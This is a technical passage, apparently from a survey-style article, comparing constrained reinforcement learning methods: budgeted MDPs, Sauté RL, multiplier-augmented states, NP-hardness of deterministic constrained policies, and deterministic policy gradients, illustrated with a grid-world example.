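On the grid, a similar rule would raise $\lambda$ when the agent takes too much risk. With a limit of 0.25 and a step size of 0.4, an episode on the short route raises $\lambda$ by 0.3 and an episode on the safe route lowers it by 0.1. If $\lambda$ starts at 1.95, the agent takes the short route once, which raises $\lambda$ to 2.25. It then takes the safe route three times, which lowers $\lambda$ back to 1.95. The agent repeats this cycle, so it takes the short route in exactly one episode out of four without ever drawing a random number.

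In Triple-QA, the learning targets for both sets of values use the next action that is best for their combination. With the ordinary Q-learning target, each set would use its own best next action. The agent on the grid would then learn that it could finish in 10 steps and that it could avoid all risk, although no route does both. The shared target resembles that of SARSA, a relative of Q-learning that uses the agent's own next action instead of the best one.

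Updating the queue too often may make learning diverge, because the value estimates don't have time to adjust to each new weight, while updating it too rarely leaves the agent with a poor weight for too long. Over $K$ steps, Triple-QA updates the queue every $K^{2/3}$ steps and resets its value estimates each time. In a run of a million steps, it would update the queue 100 times and keep each weight for 10,000 steps.

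Wei and colleagues prove that the regret is at most

$$\tilde O\!\left(\frac{\kappa\sqrt{SA}}{\delta}\,K^{5/6}\right)$$

where $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions, $\delta$ measures how far some policy can exceed the required utility, and $\kappa$ measures how much the starting state matters. The loss per step shrinks with $K^{-1/6}$, so reducing the bound tenfold takes a million times as many steps.

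The proof of zero violation requires an even longer run. For a problem with two states, two actions, $\delta = 0.5$ and $\kappa = 1$, the lowest possible value of $\kappa$, the theorem applies only after more than $10^{18}$ steps. The violation in the theorem is also a sum over the whole run, so blocks with extra utility can offset blocks with too little.

The published bounds for the methods that produce probabilities, directly or over time, compare as follows, leaving out all factors except the length of the run:

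| Method | Regret | Total violation | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Model-Free Algorithm and Regret Analysis*, $u = 1/3$ | $T^{5/6}$ | $T^{5/6}$ | the agent can query the constraint function |
| Triple-QA | $K^{5/6}$ | zero | an extremely long run and a known bound on $\kappa$ |
| Softmax of Kitamura and colleagues | $\sqrt K$ | none in any episode | linear structure and a known safe policy |

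$K$ counts episodes in the last row, while $T$ and $K$ count single steps in the others. The table shows that the guarantee is much stronger with a known safe policy and a simple structure. It doesn't show which method works best in practice, where the hidden factors and the quality of the value estimates may matter more.

Wei and colleagues describe their policy as stochastic because $Z$ keeps changing during and after learning. Freezing $Z$ when training ended would turn the agent into an ordinary greedy agent that takes the same route every time. The agent must therefore keep measuring its utility and updating the queue for as long as it runs. Anyone who knows the queue and the values could also predict its choices, so the method would not suit a security patrol that needs to surprise an intruder.

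## Adding the remaining budget or the multiplier to the state

Triple-QA chooses actions greedily but still takes each route with the right frequency, because it tracks the length of its queue. An agent can include such a number in its state. If the state includes how much cost the agent may still incur, a greedy rule can take different actions on separate visits to the same place.

For example, suppose a robot may spend at most one step of each run in a hazard, but it sometimes slides into the hazard by accident because the floor is slippery. If it has already slid into the hazard, it should avoid a risky shortcut later in the run; otherwise, it can take the shortcut. A rule based only on the robot's position has to treat both cases alike.

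### A budget for expected cost

Boutilier and Lu (2016), in *Budget Allocation using Weakly Coupled, Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, introduced budgeted MDPs to decide how much an advertiser should spend on each customer. The policy depends on the state $s$ and a budget $b$, which is the expected cost the agent may still incur. If $V_t(s,b)$ is the highest expected reward with $t$ steps left, the best deterministic choice satisfies

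$$V_t(s,b) = \max_{a,\,b'} \Big[ r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)\, V_{t-1}(s', b'_{s'}) \Big]$$

$$\text{subject to} \quad c(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)\, b'_{s'} \le b$$

The agent chooses an action, along with a separate budget $b'_{s'}$ for each possible next state. Only the average of these budgets has to fit within the remaining budget, so one state can receive more than this if others receive less.

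This lets the agent use randomness in the environment instead of tossing a coin. Suppose the agent on the grid reaches one of two shortcuts at random, with equal probability. Each has one risky step, but the first saves two steps and the second saves one. If the limit is 0.5 risky steps on average, the agent should assign a budget of 1 to the first shortcut and 0 to the second. It then takes the first shortcut whenever it comes up, which uses 0.5 risky steps and saves one step on average.

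If the limit is 0.6, the agent has 0.1 left over. To use it, the agent must take the worse shortcut a fifth of the times it appears, so it still has to randomise. When random choices are allowed, each state's value as a function of the budget is the upper edge of a convex hull. At the fork on the original grid, budgets of 0 and 1 give totals of $-12$ and $-10$ (counting each step as $-1$), and any budget $b$ in between gives $-12 + 2b$.

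In Szepesvári's two-state example, the right probability of staying in the left state depends on where the agent started, so no single stationary policy is right for every start. Adding the remaining budget to the state also solves this problem.

The constraint in that example is a minimum on the second reward, so the budget is the lowest expected total the agent may accept. In a quarter of episodes, entrance A leads to the right state, which earns 1. The total in the left state can therefore be as low as $-1/3$, because $0.25 \times 1 - 0.75 \times 1/3 = 0$. Moving right earns $-1$, so the agent moves with probability 1/3. After entrance B the total can be as low as $-2/3$, so the probability is 2/3. If the agent starts on the left, the total can be no lower than 0, so the probability is 0. Adding the budget to the state makes these three different states, so one policy can use all three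 probabilities.

The number of budget levels at which the value function bends may grow exponentially with the number of steps. In Boutilier and Lu's advertising model with 15 states and 50 steps, the function had about 3,100 straight segments per state and took almost 18 minutes to compute. Removing nearly redundant segments during the first 45 iterations reduced this to about 480 segments and 29 seconds. The largest error was 0.21, at a point where the true value was about 59.

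If many agents share one budget, almost none of them need to randomise. Boutilier and Lu's method gives each increase in budget to the customer for whom it adds the most value per unit of cost, so at most one customer ends up between two useful budget levels. If 1,000 agents on the grid shared 500.5 risky steps, 500 would take the short route, 499 would take the safe one, and one would toss a coin to choose between them.

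A budget in this model is a planned average, so actual spending can exceed it. In a simulation with a budget of 10 for each of 1,000 customers, about a third overspent. When Boutilier and Lu stopped planning for individual customers to overspend, the total value fell to between a third and a half of what it had been.

### Budgeted Q-learning

Boutilier and Lu's algorithm requires known transition probabilities and a finite set of states. In *Budgeted Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State Space* (2019), Carrara, Laroche and colleagues developed a version that learns from data with a neural network. The network takes the state and a possible next budget as input. For each action, it outputs an expected reward $Q_r$ and an expected cost $Q_c$.

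To choose an action with budget $\beta$, the agent:

1. plots each combination of action and next budget as a point, with cost on the horizontal axis and reward on the vertical axis;
2. finds the highest-reward point, taking the cheapest if several tie, and discards all points that cost more;
3. takes the upper edge of the convex hull of the remaining points;
4. finds the two neighbouring corners with costs $q_1 \le \beta < q_2$ and chooses the second with probability

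$$p = \frac{\beta - q_1}{q_2 - q_1}$$

If the budget is larger than the cost of every corner, the agent takes the highest-reward point.

At the fork on the grid, the points are $(0, -12)$ for the safe route and $(1, -10)$ for the short one. A budget of 0.25 gives $p = 0.25$, and one of 0.9 gives $p = 0.9$. As in the method of Gattami and colleagues, the learned values determine the probability because the agent keeps reward and cost separate.

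The algorithm, budgeted fitted Q, learns both outputs from a log of past steps, like fitted Q iteration. But its target uses an average of the next state's values, weighted by $p$ and $1-p$, instead of only the best action's value.

Carrara and colleagues prove that this change removes the usual convergence guarantee. In an ordinary discounted problem, one Bellman update shrinks the largest difference between two value estimates to at most $\gamma$ times its size. With a budget, the update can magnify the difference without limit. Suppose the budget is 0.001 and the agent has two actions, a rewarding one with an estimated cost of 0.001 and an unrewarding one, both within budget. If both estimated costs rise by 0.001, only the unrewarding action remains within budget, and the value drops sharply.

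Training did converge in their experiments. They conjecture that it converges if, in each state, the reward value rises by less than $1/\gamma - 1$ per unit of cost. This limit is about 0.11 for $\gamma = 0.9$, while on the grid the reward value rises by 2 per unit of cost. Two of their three test problems used $\gamma = 1$, for which no value function can meet the condition, so the conjecture doesn't explain the convergence there.

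Another weakness is that the agent passes on the same budget whatever state comes next. With the two shortcuts and a limit of 0.5, it would take each shortcut half the time it appears and save 0.75 steps on average. An agent that could give each next state a different budget would save a full step on average. Carrara and colleagues state that their greedy policy is optimal for every state and budget, but this example is a counterexample.

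Their first experiment had a safe corridor with low rewards and a risky one with high rewards. Ordinary exploration collected data mostly from the risky corridor, and the resulting policy did badly on small budgets. Drawing the starting budget at random for each episode produced data from both corridors. As the budget rose, the trained agent shifted gradually from the safe corridor to the risky one, which a deterministic policy could not do.

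The other two experiments compared the algorithm with fitted Q iteration at a range of fixed multipliers. In one, a dialogue system filled in a form by asking the user either to speak, which could cause recognition errors, or to use the keypad, which could make the user hang up. In the other, a car could overtake slow traffic by driving in the oncoming lane. One budgeted network did almost as well as the fixed-multiplier policies, and its results varied less between runs. The fixed-multiplier policies also needed ten times as many training runs.

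The dialogue system kept within all its budgets, but the car, with a budget of 0, still had an average cost of about 0.1, roughly equivalent to spending a tenth of its time in the oncoming lane. Carrara and colleagues attribute this to underestimated costs, caused by learning from samples and by the network's approximation errors.

### A limit on every episode

Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, add the budget that the agent actually has left, $z$, which starts at the limit $d$. If a step costs $c$, the new budget is

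$$z' = \frac{z - c}{\gamma}$$

Dividing by $\gamma$ accounts for discounting. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a limit of 1, a first step that costs 0.5 leaves a budget of 0.5. Each unit of cost in the next step counts as only 0.9, so the remaining budget allows a cost of about 0.56 in that step.

The agent minimises the usual cost of its task while $z$ is at least 0 and receives a large penalty $n$ in every step once $z$ is negative. With $\tilde c_n$ for this altered task cost, the best value satisfies an ordinary Bellman equation in the larger state:

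$$V(s,z) = \min_a \Big[ \tilde c_n(s,z,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\, V(s',z') \Big]$$

If the penalty is infinite and some policy has a finite total cost, the solution keeps every episode within the limit with probability one. With finitely many actions, a deterministic policy is enough, so Q-learning or DQN could learn it. A finite penalty only approximates this guarantee, because the agent may accept a small chance of overspending if the gain is large enough.

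The greedy rule works here because the limit now applies to each episode instead of to the average over episodes. On the grid with a limit of 0.5, one trip through the risky region leaves the budget at $-0.5$, so the agent always takes the safe route instead of splitting its episodes between the two routes.

Sootla and colleagues tested the method with policy-based and model-based algorithms but not with Q-learning or DQN. They used three standard policy-based methods, PPO, TRPO and SAC, in a task where the agent swings up a pendulum. With the remaining budget added to the state, all three stayed within the limit in every test episode. With a Lagrange multiplier, they sometimes exceeded the limit. In the harder Safety Gym tasks, where a robot has to reach a goal without entering hazards, the method broke the limit only a few times. Two methods that limit the average cost did better at the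 task but broke the limit regularly.

In some tasks, the agent doesn't need the remaining budget in its state. Removing it made little difference in the swing-up task, because all the episodes started from similar positions and the agent had nearly the same budget left at the same point in each one. With a double pendulum, removing the budget made the agent too cautious, and it performed much worse.

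The size of the penalty matters too. In the double pendulum task, raising the penalty $n$ from 0 to 100 reduced the number of episodes that broke the limit, but values of 10,000 and above led to more of them. Sootla and colleagues attribute the increase to numerical problems in training. Their method does not prevent violations while the agent is learning.

Other methods combine a remaining budget with different ways of enforcing it. In *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023), an agent in a grid world needed both the accumulated cost and a penalty to perform well. In a driving task, the accumulated cost alone kept the agent safe but made it overly cautious. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes SIMMER, a successor to Sauté RL that also varies the budget on a schedule.

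An agent that knows how much of the budget each action uses can do without penalties. *Learning Multi-Timescale Interventions under Safety and Resource Constraints* (2025) removes any action that would use more than the remaining budget. The agent can always do nothing, which uses none of the budget, so it never exceeds the limit. This works for a limited supply of medicine or fuel but not for collisions, which depend on chance.

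### Combining a risk budget with random choices

*ProSh* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) gives an example in which the best policy under a cost limit of 0.5 chooses between two actions with equal probability. Sauté RL cannot find this policy, because one of the actions leads to a cost above 0.5. A conventional shield, which blocks unsafe actions one at a time, cannot find it either.

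ProSh uses a shield that adjusts action probabilities. The agent has a budget for expected cost, as in a budgeted MDP, and proposes a probability and a budget for each action. If the average proposed budget exceeds the current budget, the shield mixes in the action with the lowest learned cost just often enough to bring the average down to the current budget.

On the grid with a limit of 0.25, suppose the agent proposes the short route 60% of the time, which would use 0.6 risky steps on average. The safe route uses none, so the shield switches to it with probability $(0.6 - 0.25)/0.6$, or about 58%. In the other 42% of cases, the agent follows its original proposal and takes the short route 60% of the time, so it takes the short route in exactly 25% of all cases.

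The safety of the result depends on the learned costs. If the estimate of the lowest achievable cost is wrong by at most $\Delta$, the expected total cost can exceed the starting budget by at most

$$\frac{2\Delta}{1-\gamma}$$

provided the starting budget is large enough for the safest policy. For $\gamma = 0.99$, an error of 0.05 allows an excess of 10, which is as large as the limit in four of the six tests.

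Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove near-optimality only for deterministic environments. When chance determines the next state, ProSh adjusts the budget for the lowest cost achievable there, but not for how much reward the agent could gain by taking more risk. The agent can avoid both shortcuts at zero cost, so both shortcuts receive the same budget, and the agent again saves 0.75 steps instead of 1. They suggest learning how worthwhile risk is in each state.

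In the experiments, ProSh trained an actor that outputs two actions and the probability of each. In two tasks where a simulated animal or robot had to run quickly, ProSh kept its average cost within the limit throughout training. In one of these, a version of Sauté RL was also safe and earned more reward. In two harder navigation tasks, the Sauté version stayed safe but earned very little reward. ProSh earned more and kept its average cost within the limit, although the cost exceeded the limit in some runs. These comparisons are not very precise because there were only three runs per algorithm.

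### A multiplier in the state

Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, add the multipliers, rather than a budget, to the state. Their first example is a monitoring task with three places, $R_0$, $R_1$ and $R_2$. From $R_0$, the agent must go to $R_1$ or $R_2$. From either of those, it can stay or return to $R_0$. It must spend at least a third of its time in each of $R_1$ and $R_2$, while spending as much time as possible in $R_0$.

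An agent that chooses between its two options with equal probability spends a third of its time in each place, which is optimal. But no fixed weighting of the rewards identifies this policy. Let time in $R_0$ be worth 1 and time in the other places be worth $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$:

| Weights | Best policies |
|---|---|
| both below 1 | spend half the time in $R_0$ |
| $\lambda_1$ above 1 and above $\lambda_2$ | stay in $R_1$ |
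| $\lambda_2$ above 1 and above $\lambda_1$ | stay in $R_2$ |
| both equal to 1 | every policy ties |

An agent with memory doesn't need to act randomly. It can repeat the cycle $R_0, R_1, R_1, R_0, R_2, R_2$, which also gives each place a third of the time. The multipliers can serve as this memory because they record how far the agent has fallen behind on each requirement.

Training and execution are separate. During training, the agent draws many combinations of state and multipliers and learns a policy $\pi(s,\lambda)$ for the reward

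$$r_\lambda(s,a) = r_0(s,a) + \sum_i \lambda_i\,\big(r_i(s,a) - c_i\big)$$

where $r_0$ is the objective, $r_i$ is the reward for the $i$-th requirement and $c_i$ is its minimum average. Any reinforcement learning algorithm can do this, including Q-learning with $\lambda$ as an extra input. During execution, the agent follows the policy for $T_0$ steps at a time and then updates each multiplier:

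$$\lambda_i \leftarrow \max\Big(0,\; \lambda_i - \eta\,\big(\text{average of } r_i \text{ over the last } T_0 \text{ steps} - c_i\big)\Big)$$

If the agent spends too little time in $R_1$, $\lambda_1$ rises until the learned policy takes the agent there. This works like the repeated game between policy and multiplier, but one network replaces the stored policies and the agent does not retrain when $\lambda$ changes.

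Calvo-Fullana and colleagues compared this with a method that keeps training its policy while the multiplier changes. In the monitoring task, $\lambda_1$ passed 1 after about 382,000 updates, but that method's policy did not switch until about 390,000. The agent with $\lambda$ in its state switched as soon as $\lambda_1$ passed 1.

They prove that the average over a single infinitely long run meets every requirement with probability one. The average reward is within $\eta B^2/2$ of the optimum, where $B$ is an upper bound on the size of $r_i - c_i$. With $\eta = 0.5$ and $B = 2/3$, as in the monitoring task, the fraction of time the agent spends in $R_0$ could be up to 0.11 below the optimum. The proof assumes that training finds the best policy for every multiplier and that some policy exceeds every requirement by a margin.

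The update rule bounds the shortfall in a finite run, which the theorem does not. If the multipliers start at zero, the average shortfall on requirement $i$ after $K$ updates is at most $\lambda_i/(\eta K)$, where $\lambda_i$ is the latest value of that requirement's multiplier. For a multiplier of about 1 and $\eta = 0.5$, this bound is about 0.02 after 100 updates. Reducing $\eta$ to 0.05 cuts the possible loss of reward tenfold but raises the possible shortfall to about 0.2. Choosing $\eta$ therefore involves a tradeoff between long-run performance and how soon the agent meets its requirements.

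In a larger test, the agent had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions of a square. All 100 test runs of 200,000 steps met the requirements. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues trained the agent with a policy-gradient method, so the experiment does not show how well a value-based learner would do.

The agent must keep updating the multipliers after training, just as Triple-QA must keep updating its queue. If episodes are short, it must also carry the multipliers over from one episode to the next. On the grid, an agent that reset $\lambda$ to zero at the start of every episode would always take the short route.

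### Tracking the total violation

Yu, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, add the total violation so far, $z$, and derive the price of further violations from it. Each step earns

$$\tilde r = r + \Phi(z) - \Phi(z')$$

where $\Phi$ is zero for negative $z$, rises slowly at first and then becomes a straight line with slope $\Lambda$. The agent therefore pays more for a violation if it has already accumulated many. When the rewards of all steps are added up, the intermediate values of $\Phi$ cancel, so the total penalty depends only on the final $z$.

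Suppose an agent on the grid may average up to 0.5 risky steps per episode over 1,000 episodes, and the slope of $\Phi$ rises evenly from 0 at $z = 0$ to 4 at $z = 10$. Each trip on the short route saves two steps, so the agent should keep taking it until the slope reaches 2, at $z = 5$. It then takes the short route 505 times and averages 0.505 risky steps per episode, without choosing at random.

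Their algorithm estimates the transition probabilities, plans with value iteration and acts greedily in the larger state. Over $T$ steps, both its regret and its total violation grow roughly with $\sqrt T$, with high probability. Reducing the average loss per step tenfold takes about 100 times as many steps, compared with a million times as many under Triple-QA's bound. Unlike Triple-QA, it has to learn a model, and it also needs to know by what margin some policy can satisfy the constraint.

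### The cost of a larger state

In a table, every number added to the state multiplies the number of states. With 101 budget levels, a problem with 10,000 states grows to about a million, and with three separate budgets it grows to about ten billion. A neural network can take the budget as one more input, but it has to learn how the best action changes with the budget. In budgeted fitted Q, the driving agent had five actions and 101 possible next budgets, so the algorithm had to compare up to 505 points for each next state in the log.

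The amount of data needed does not have to grow as fast as the table. The budget changes by a known rule after each cost, so the agent only has to learn how the original state changes. It can reuse each recorded step for every budget level. Yu and colleagues use this in their proof.

Rounding a budget can make a limit useless. If the agent rounds its remaining budget to the nearest 0.01 after every step, a cost of 0.004 never reduces it. Always rounding down is safe but subtracts 0.01 for that step, more than twice the true cost. Yu and colleagues use a spacing of $1/\sqrt T$, which keeps the total rounding error to at most $\sqrt T/2$. For 10,000 steps, this requires about four million levels of $z$. The number of calculations grows with $S^2 A\, T^{5/2}$, where $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions, so even a problem with ten states and four actions would need roughly four trillion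 calculations over those 10,000 steps.

The agent is also harder to test, because its behaviour in a given place depends on its history. An engineer who wants to know what a robot will do at a junction has to check every remaining budget or multiplier value it could arrive with.

Sauté RL and the multiplier method update the number they add to the state from the costs or rewards they observe, which is impossible if damage is discovered only months later. Budgeted fitted Q avoids this problem because it passes a planned budget from one step to the next without measuring anything. But it can't correct a wrong cost estimate while it runs, and the car with a budget of 0 would keep entering the oncoming lane.

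## Restricting the search to deterministic policies

A designer can also search only for the best deterministic policy that meets the limits. In Szepesvári's two-state example, this can halve the reward, but some designers would accept the loss.

In *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, Szepesvári imagines a website that rolls a die to decide what each customer sees. Customers could reasonably ask who is accountable for the result, how the company explains it and whether it is reproducible. Carefully controlled pseudorandom numbers would let the company replay the roll, but would not explain why one customer got a worse offer than another. *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (McMahan, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that changes lanes at random, and adds that deterministic policies help several agents coordinate.

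### A search as hard as finding a tour

A linear programme can solve a finite CMDP efficiently when randomised policies are allowed. Restricting the search to deterministic policies makes the problem NP-hard, which means that an algorithm that solved every case in polynomial time (a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size) would yield one for every problem whose solutions are easy to check. Nobody knows of such an algorithm.

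Szepesvári's proof uses the Hamiltonian cycle problem, a classic NP-complete problem. Given some points, or vertices, joined by one-way links, it asks whether a route can visit every vertex exactly once and return to its start. To turn this into a constrained decision problem:

1. Make each vertex a state and each outgoing link an action that always moves the agent along that link.
2. Pick a starting vertex, and give the agent a reward of 1 whenever it leaves that vertex and 0 otherwise.
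3. Require the discounted total to equal $1/(1-\gamma^N)$, where $N$ is the number of vertices.

A deterministic policy leaves a vertex by the same link every time. The agent therefore either never returns to the start, which gives a total of 1, or returns every $m$ steps, which gives

$$1 + \gamma^m + \gamma^{2m} + \dots = \frac{1}{1-\gamma^m}$$

With four vertices and $\gamma = 0.5$, the possible totals are:

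| Return to the start | Discounted total |
|---|---|
| never | 1 |
| every 4 steps | 1.067 |
| every 3 steps | 1.143 |
| every 2 steps | 1.333 |
| every step | 2 |

Only a four-step loop gives the required 1.067. The agent cannot pass through another vertex twice, because it would leave by the same link both times and circle there forever. The four steps therefore visit four different vertices, so the loop is a tour. An algorithm that could determine whether a feasible deterministic policy exists could also determine whether a tour exists.

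Requiring an exact total takes two constraints, a minimum and a maximum. With only the maximum, the agent can find a feasible policy by solving an ordinary MDP, but finding the best feasible deterministic policy is still hard. If the agent maximises the total subject to a maximum of 1.067, the best deterministic policy reaches 1.067 only if a tour exists.

A randomised policy can meet the requirement without a tour. Suppose the network contains a two-step loop through the start and a path that never returns. An agent that follows the loop in a fifth of its episodes and the path in the rest averages $0.2 \times 1.333 + 0.8 \times 1 = 1.067$. Randomised policies can achieve every average total between the lowest and the highest, so checking feasibility here only requires solving two ordinary MDPs.

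An agent with memory could also avoid the requirement. If the links allow it, the agent could go from the start to vertex A, on to B, back to A and then back to the start, returning every four steps without ever visiting the fourth vertex. The argument therefore applies to deterministic policies that depend only on the current state.

Feinberg (2000), in *Constrained Discounted Markov Decision Processes and Hamiltonian Cycles*, proved that finding an optimal deterministic policy is NP-hard for constrained discounted problems with finitely many states and actions. The paper also shows that finding an optimal stationary policy is NP-hard, even if the policy may randomise, for constrained problems that add up several rewards with different discount factors. Szepesvári's version is about whether any feasible deterministic policy exists, rather than which one is best.

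### Settling for nearly optimal

These results are about finding exact solutions in the hardest cases. McMahan's 2024 algorithm finds a nearly optimal deterministic policy in polynomial time for problems with one constraint and a fixed number of steps. It reverses the problem by looking for the lowest cost at which the agent can earn a given reward.

To do this, McMahan adds a demand $v$ to the state, which is the expected reward the agent must still earn. The agent chooses an action $a$ and a demand $v_{s'}$ for each possible next state, such that

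$$r(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)\, v_{s'} \ge v$$

The algorithm calculates the lowest cost for each starting demand, then picks the highest demand whose cost is within the limit. On the grid of Cai and colleagues, where each step counts as $-1$, a demand of $-12$ can be met with no risky steps, while $-10$ requires one. If the limit is 0.9, the algorithm picks $-12$ and takes the safe route.

There may be far too many possible demands, and even more ways of combining them across next states. McMahan therefore rounds demands down to a coarse scale. The algorithm also sets the demands for one next state at a time, rounding the running total at each step. Lower demands are easier to meet, so rounding can lose some reward but never makes the policy exceed the cost limit.

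If $V^*$ is the reward of the best deterministic policy, the algorithm finds one that earns at least $V^* - \epsilon$ in time proportional to

$$\frac{H^7 S^5 A\, r_{\max}^3}{\epsilon^3}$$

where $H$ is the number of steps, $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions, and $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward in absolute value. With ten steps, ten states, four actions, rewards of at most 1 and $\epsilon = 0.1$, this is about four quadrillion, though McMahan also describes a faster variant.

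The guarantee requires rewards whose size is at most polynomial in the size of the problem. Another version allows much larger rewards, provided they are not negative, and guarantees a value of at least $(1-\epsilon)V^*$. McMahan argues that such assumptions are unavoidable. Both versions need known transition probabilities, so they are planning methods, not learning methods.

McMahan presents the result as answering a question open since Feinberg's proof nearly 25 years earlier. But the policies can depend on history, with the demand serving as a form of memory, so the guarantee does not cover the memoryless policies in the Hamiltonian cycle argument.

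With two constraints, even finding a feasible deterministic policy is NP-hard. McMahan (2025), in *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, therefore relaxes the cost limits instead of accepting a lower reward. The algorithm adds cost budgets to the state and rounds them up. The resulting policy has a value of at least $V^*$ but may exceed each limit by up to $\epsilon$.

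The algorithm runs in polynomial time if the number of constraints is fixed and the costs are polynomially bounded. But with ten steps, ten states, costs between 0 and 1 and $\epsilon = 0.1$, each additional constraint multiplies the bound on its running time by $10^{13}$. If the number of constraints grows as a power of the problem's size, even finding a policy within $\epsilon$ of every limit is NP-hard.

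An engineer who cannot accept any violation could lower each limit by $\epsilon$ before running the algorithm. The policy would then meet the original limits, but its reward would be guaranteed only relative to the best policy under the stricter limits. On the grid with a limit of 1, lowering the limit to 0.95 rules out the short route and makes the path two steps longer.

### When the state supplies the randomness

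In atomless problems, a deterministic policy can do everything a randomised one can. A problem is atomless if no single state has a positive probability of being the starting state, or of being the next state after any action. Controlling a robot whose position varies continuously because of wind and sensor noise may be such a problem.

In *Sufficiency of Deterministic Policies for Atomless Discounted and Uniformly Absorbing MDPs*, Feinberg and Piunovskiy prove that for every policy in a discounted atomless problem, some deterministic policy that depends only on the current state has the same expected total rewards and costs. The theorem covers any finite number of rewards and costs, provided they are bounded and the starting distribution is fixed.

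A deterministic policy can use the state in place of a random number. Suppose the agent on the grid starts at a position $x$ that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1 within the start cell. If it takes the short route whenever $x$ is below 0.25, it does so in a quarter of its episodes, even though $x$ determines the route.

The same idea works with several constraints. Dvoretzky and colleagues had already proved a one-step version for finitely many actions, using Lyapunov's convexity theorem. The theorem implies that if several quantities are spread over a set with nothing concentrated at a single point, some part of the set contains exactly a quarter of each. The agent can match several averages at once by taking one action in that part and another elsewhere.

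A computer stores $x$ to a finite number of digits, so the match is not quite exact in practice. With 100 equally likely positions, for example, the agent can set the frequency of the short route only in steps of one percentage point, which would usually be accurate enough.

Q-learning may be unable to find a suitable deterministic policy even when one exists. If $x$ has no effect on the steps or the risk, the two routes still tie at $\lambda = 2$ for every $x$, and nothing in the learned values favours switching at 0.25. The threshold is also arbitrary, so citing the rule would explain little to someone harmed on the short route.

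Both problems disappear if $x$ affects the risk. Suppose the short route has an expected $2x$ risky steps, so the average over all starting positions is still 1. With a penalty of $\lambda$ per risky step, its combined cost is $10 + 2\lambda x$, compared with 12 for the safe route. The greedy policy therefore takes the short route whenever $x < 1/\lambda$. For $\lambda \ge 1$, its average risk is

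$$\int_0^{1/\lambda} 2x\,dx = \frac{1}{\lambda^2}$$

At $\lambda = 2$, the risk is exactly 0.25. The agent takes the short route in half its episodes and averages 11 steps. If it chose its route at random without regard to $x$, it could take the short route in only a quarter of episodes and would average 11.5 steps.

The average risk now changes smoothly with $\lambda$. At $\lambda = 2.01$ it is about 0.248, whereas on the original grid the same change in $\lambda$ would make the risk jump. The routes tie only at $x = 0.5$, which has probability zero, so it doesn't matter how the agent breaks the tie. Q-learning with a well-chosen penalty can therefore solve this constrained problem if its value estimates are accurate.

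### Deterministic policy gradients

The theorem for atomless problems also supports methods that train a deterministic policy directly. *Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Continuous-Space Constrained MDPs* (Rozada, Ding and colleagues, 2024) studies problems with continuous states and actions, such as steering angles. It proves that if the problem is atomless and some policy satisfies the constraint with room to spare, the best multiplier gives the correct optimal value even when only deterministic policies are allowed.

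As in finite problems, the multiplier alone may not identify the right policy. Their algorithm, D-PGPD, therefore adjusts the policy and the multiplier together. In each state, the new action is

$$\pi_{t+1}(s) = \arg\max_a \left[ A_t(s,a) - \frac{1}{2\eta}\,\|a - \pi_t(s)\|^2 \right]$$

where $A_t(s,a)$ is the advantage of action $a$ over the current policy at the current multiplier, and $\eta$ is the step size. The second term keeps the new action close to the old one. Small penalties on large actions and large multipliers help to damp the swings between policy and multiplier.

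The convergence proof assumes that the action values, including the penalty on large actions, are concave in the action, which informally means that they have a single peak. This assumption fails, for example, when a car is heading for a tree and can safely steer left or right but not continue straight ahead. It therefore excludes many problems in which the agent has to choose between two separate alternatives, as it does on the grid.

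If the action values are concave even without the penalty, the last policy comes within $\epsilon$ of the optimal reward and of satisfying the constraint after roughly $\epsilon^{-6}$ updates. If the algorithm has to estimate values from simulated runs, it needs roughly $\epsilon^{-18}$ runs. Halving $\epsilon$ would multiply the number of runs by about 262,000. Rozada and colleagues acknowledge that there may be room for improvement.

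In the experiments, a robot had to reach a target while limiting its velocity, and a controller had to slow a fluid while limiting its total effort. D-PGPD's oscillations died down, and it settled on policies that met the constraints. An earlier method, PGDual, achieved a similar average reward but kept oscillating, and its final policies violated the constraints.

*Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, by Montenegro, Cesani and colleagues, presents C-PG, an algorithm that adds random noise to the actions or to the policy's parameters during training and removes it when training ends. The noise lets the agent explore, whereas D-PGPD relies on randomness in the environment for exploration.

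C-PG can handle several constraints. Its last policy converges to the optimum if the problem satisfies a gradient domination condition. Roughly, this condition keeps the gradient large whenever the policy is far from the best one for the current multipliers, so training cannot get stuck. Under further conditions on the noise, the policy without noise converges to the optimal deterministic policy. Montenegro and colleagues criticise D-PGPD for handling only one constraint, although Rozada and colleagues report that their results extend to several.

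Switching off the noise can break the constraint if a small change in the action has a large effect. Suppose the agent on the grid takes the short route whenever a steering signal is above zero, and training adds normally distributed noise to the signal. If the mean signal is 1.28 standard deviations above zero, the agent takes the short route 90% of the time, which satisfies a limit of 0.9. Without the noise, it takes the short route every time and breaks the limit. Reducing the noise during training does not help, because the mean can shrink along with it.

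### Taking one policy out of a mixture

An engineer who has trained a mixture of greedy policies can deploy just one of them without further training. Le and colleagues suggest choosing it using the estimates that their fitted Q evaluation has already produced for each policy. The engineer discards every policy whose estimated costs exceed a limit and keeps the one with the best objective value among the rest.

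With one constraint, a mixture that meets the limit always contains at least one policy that also meets it, since the policies' costs cannot all be above their average. But that policy may be more cautious than the limit requires, as the safe route on the grid is when the limit is 0.9.

With two or more constraints, every deterministic policy may violate at least one of them. On the grid, for example, only an even mixture of the two routes can meet limits of 11 steps and 0.5 risky steps.

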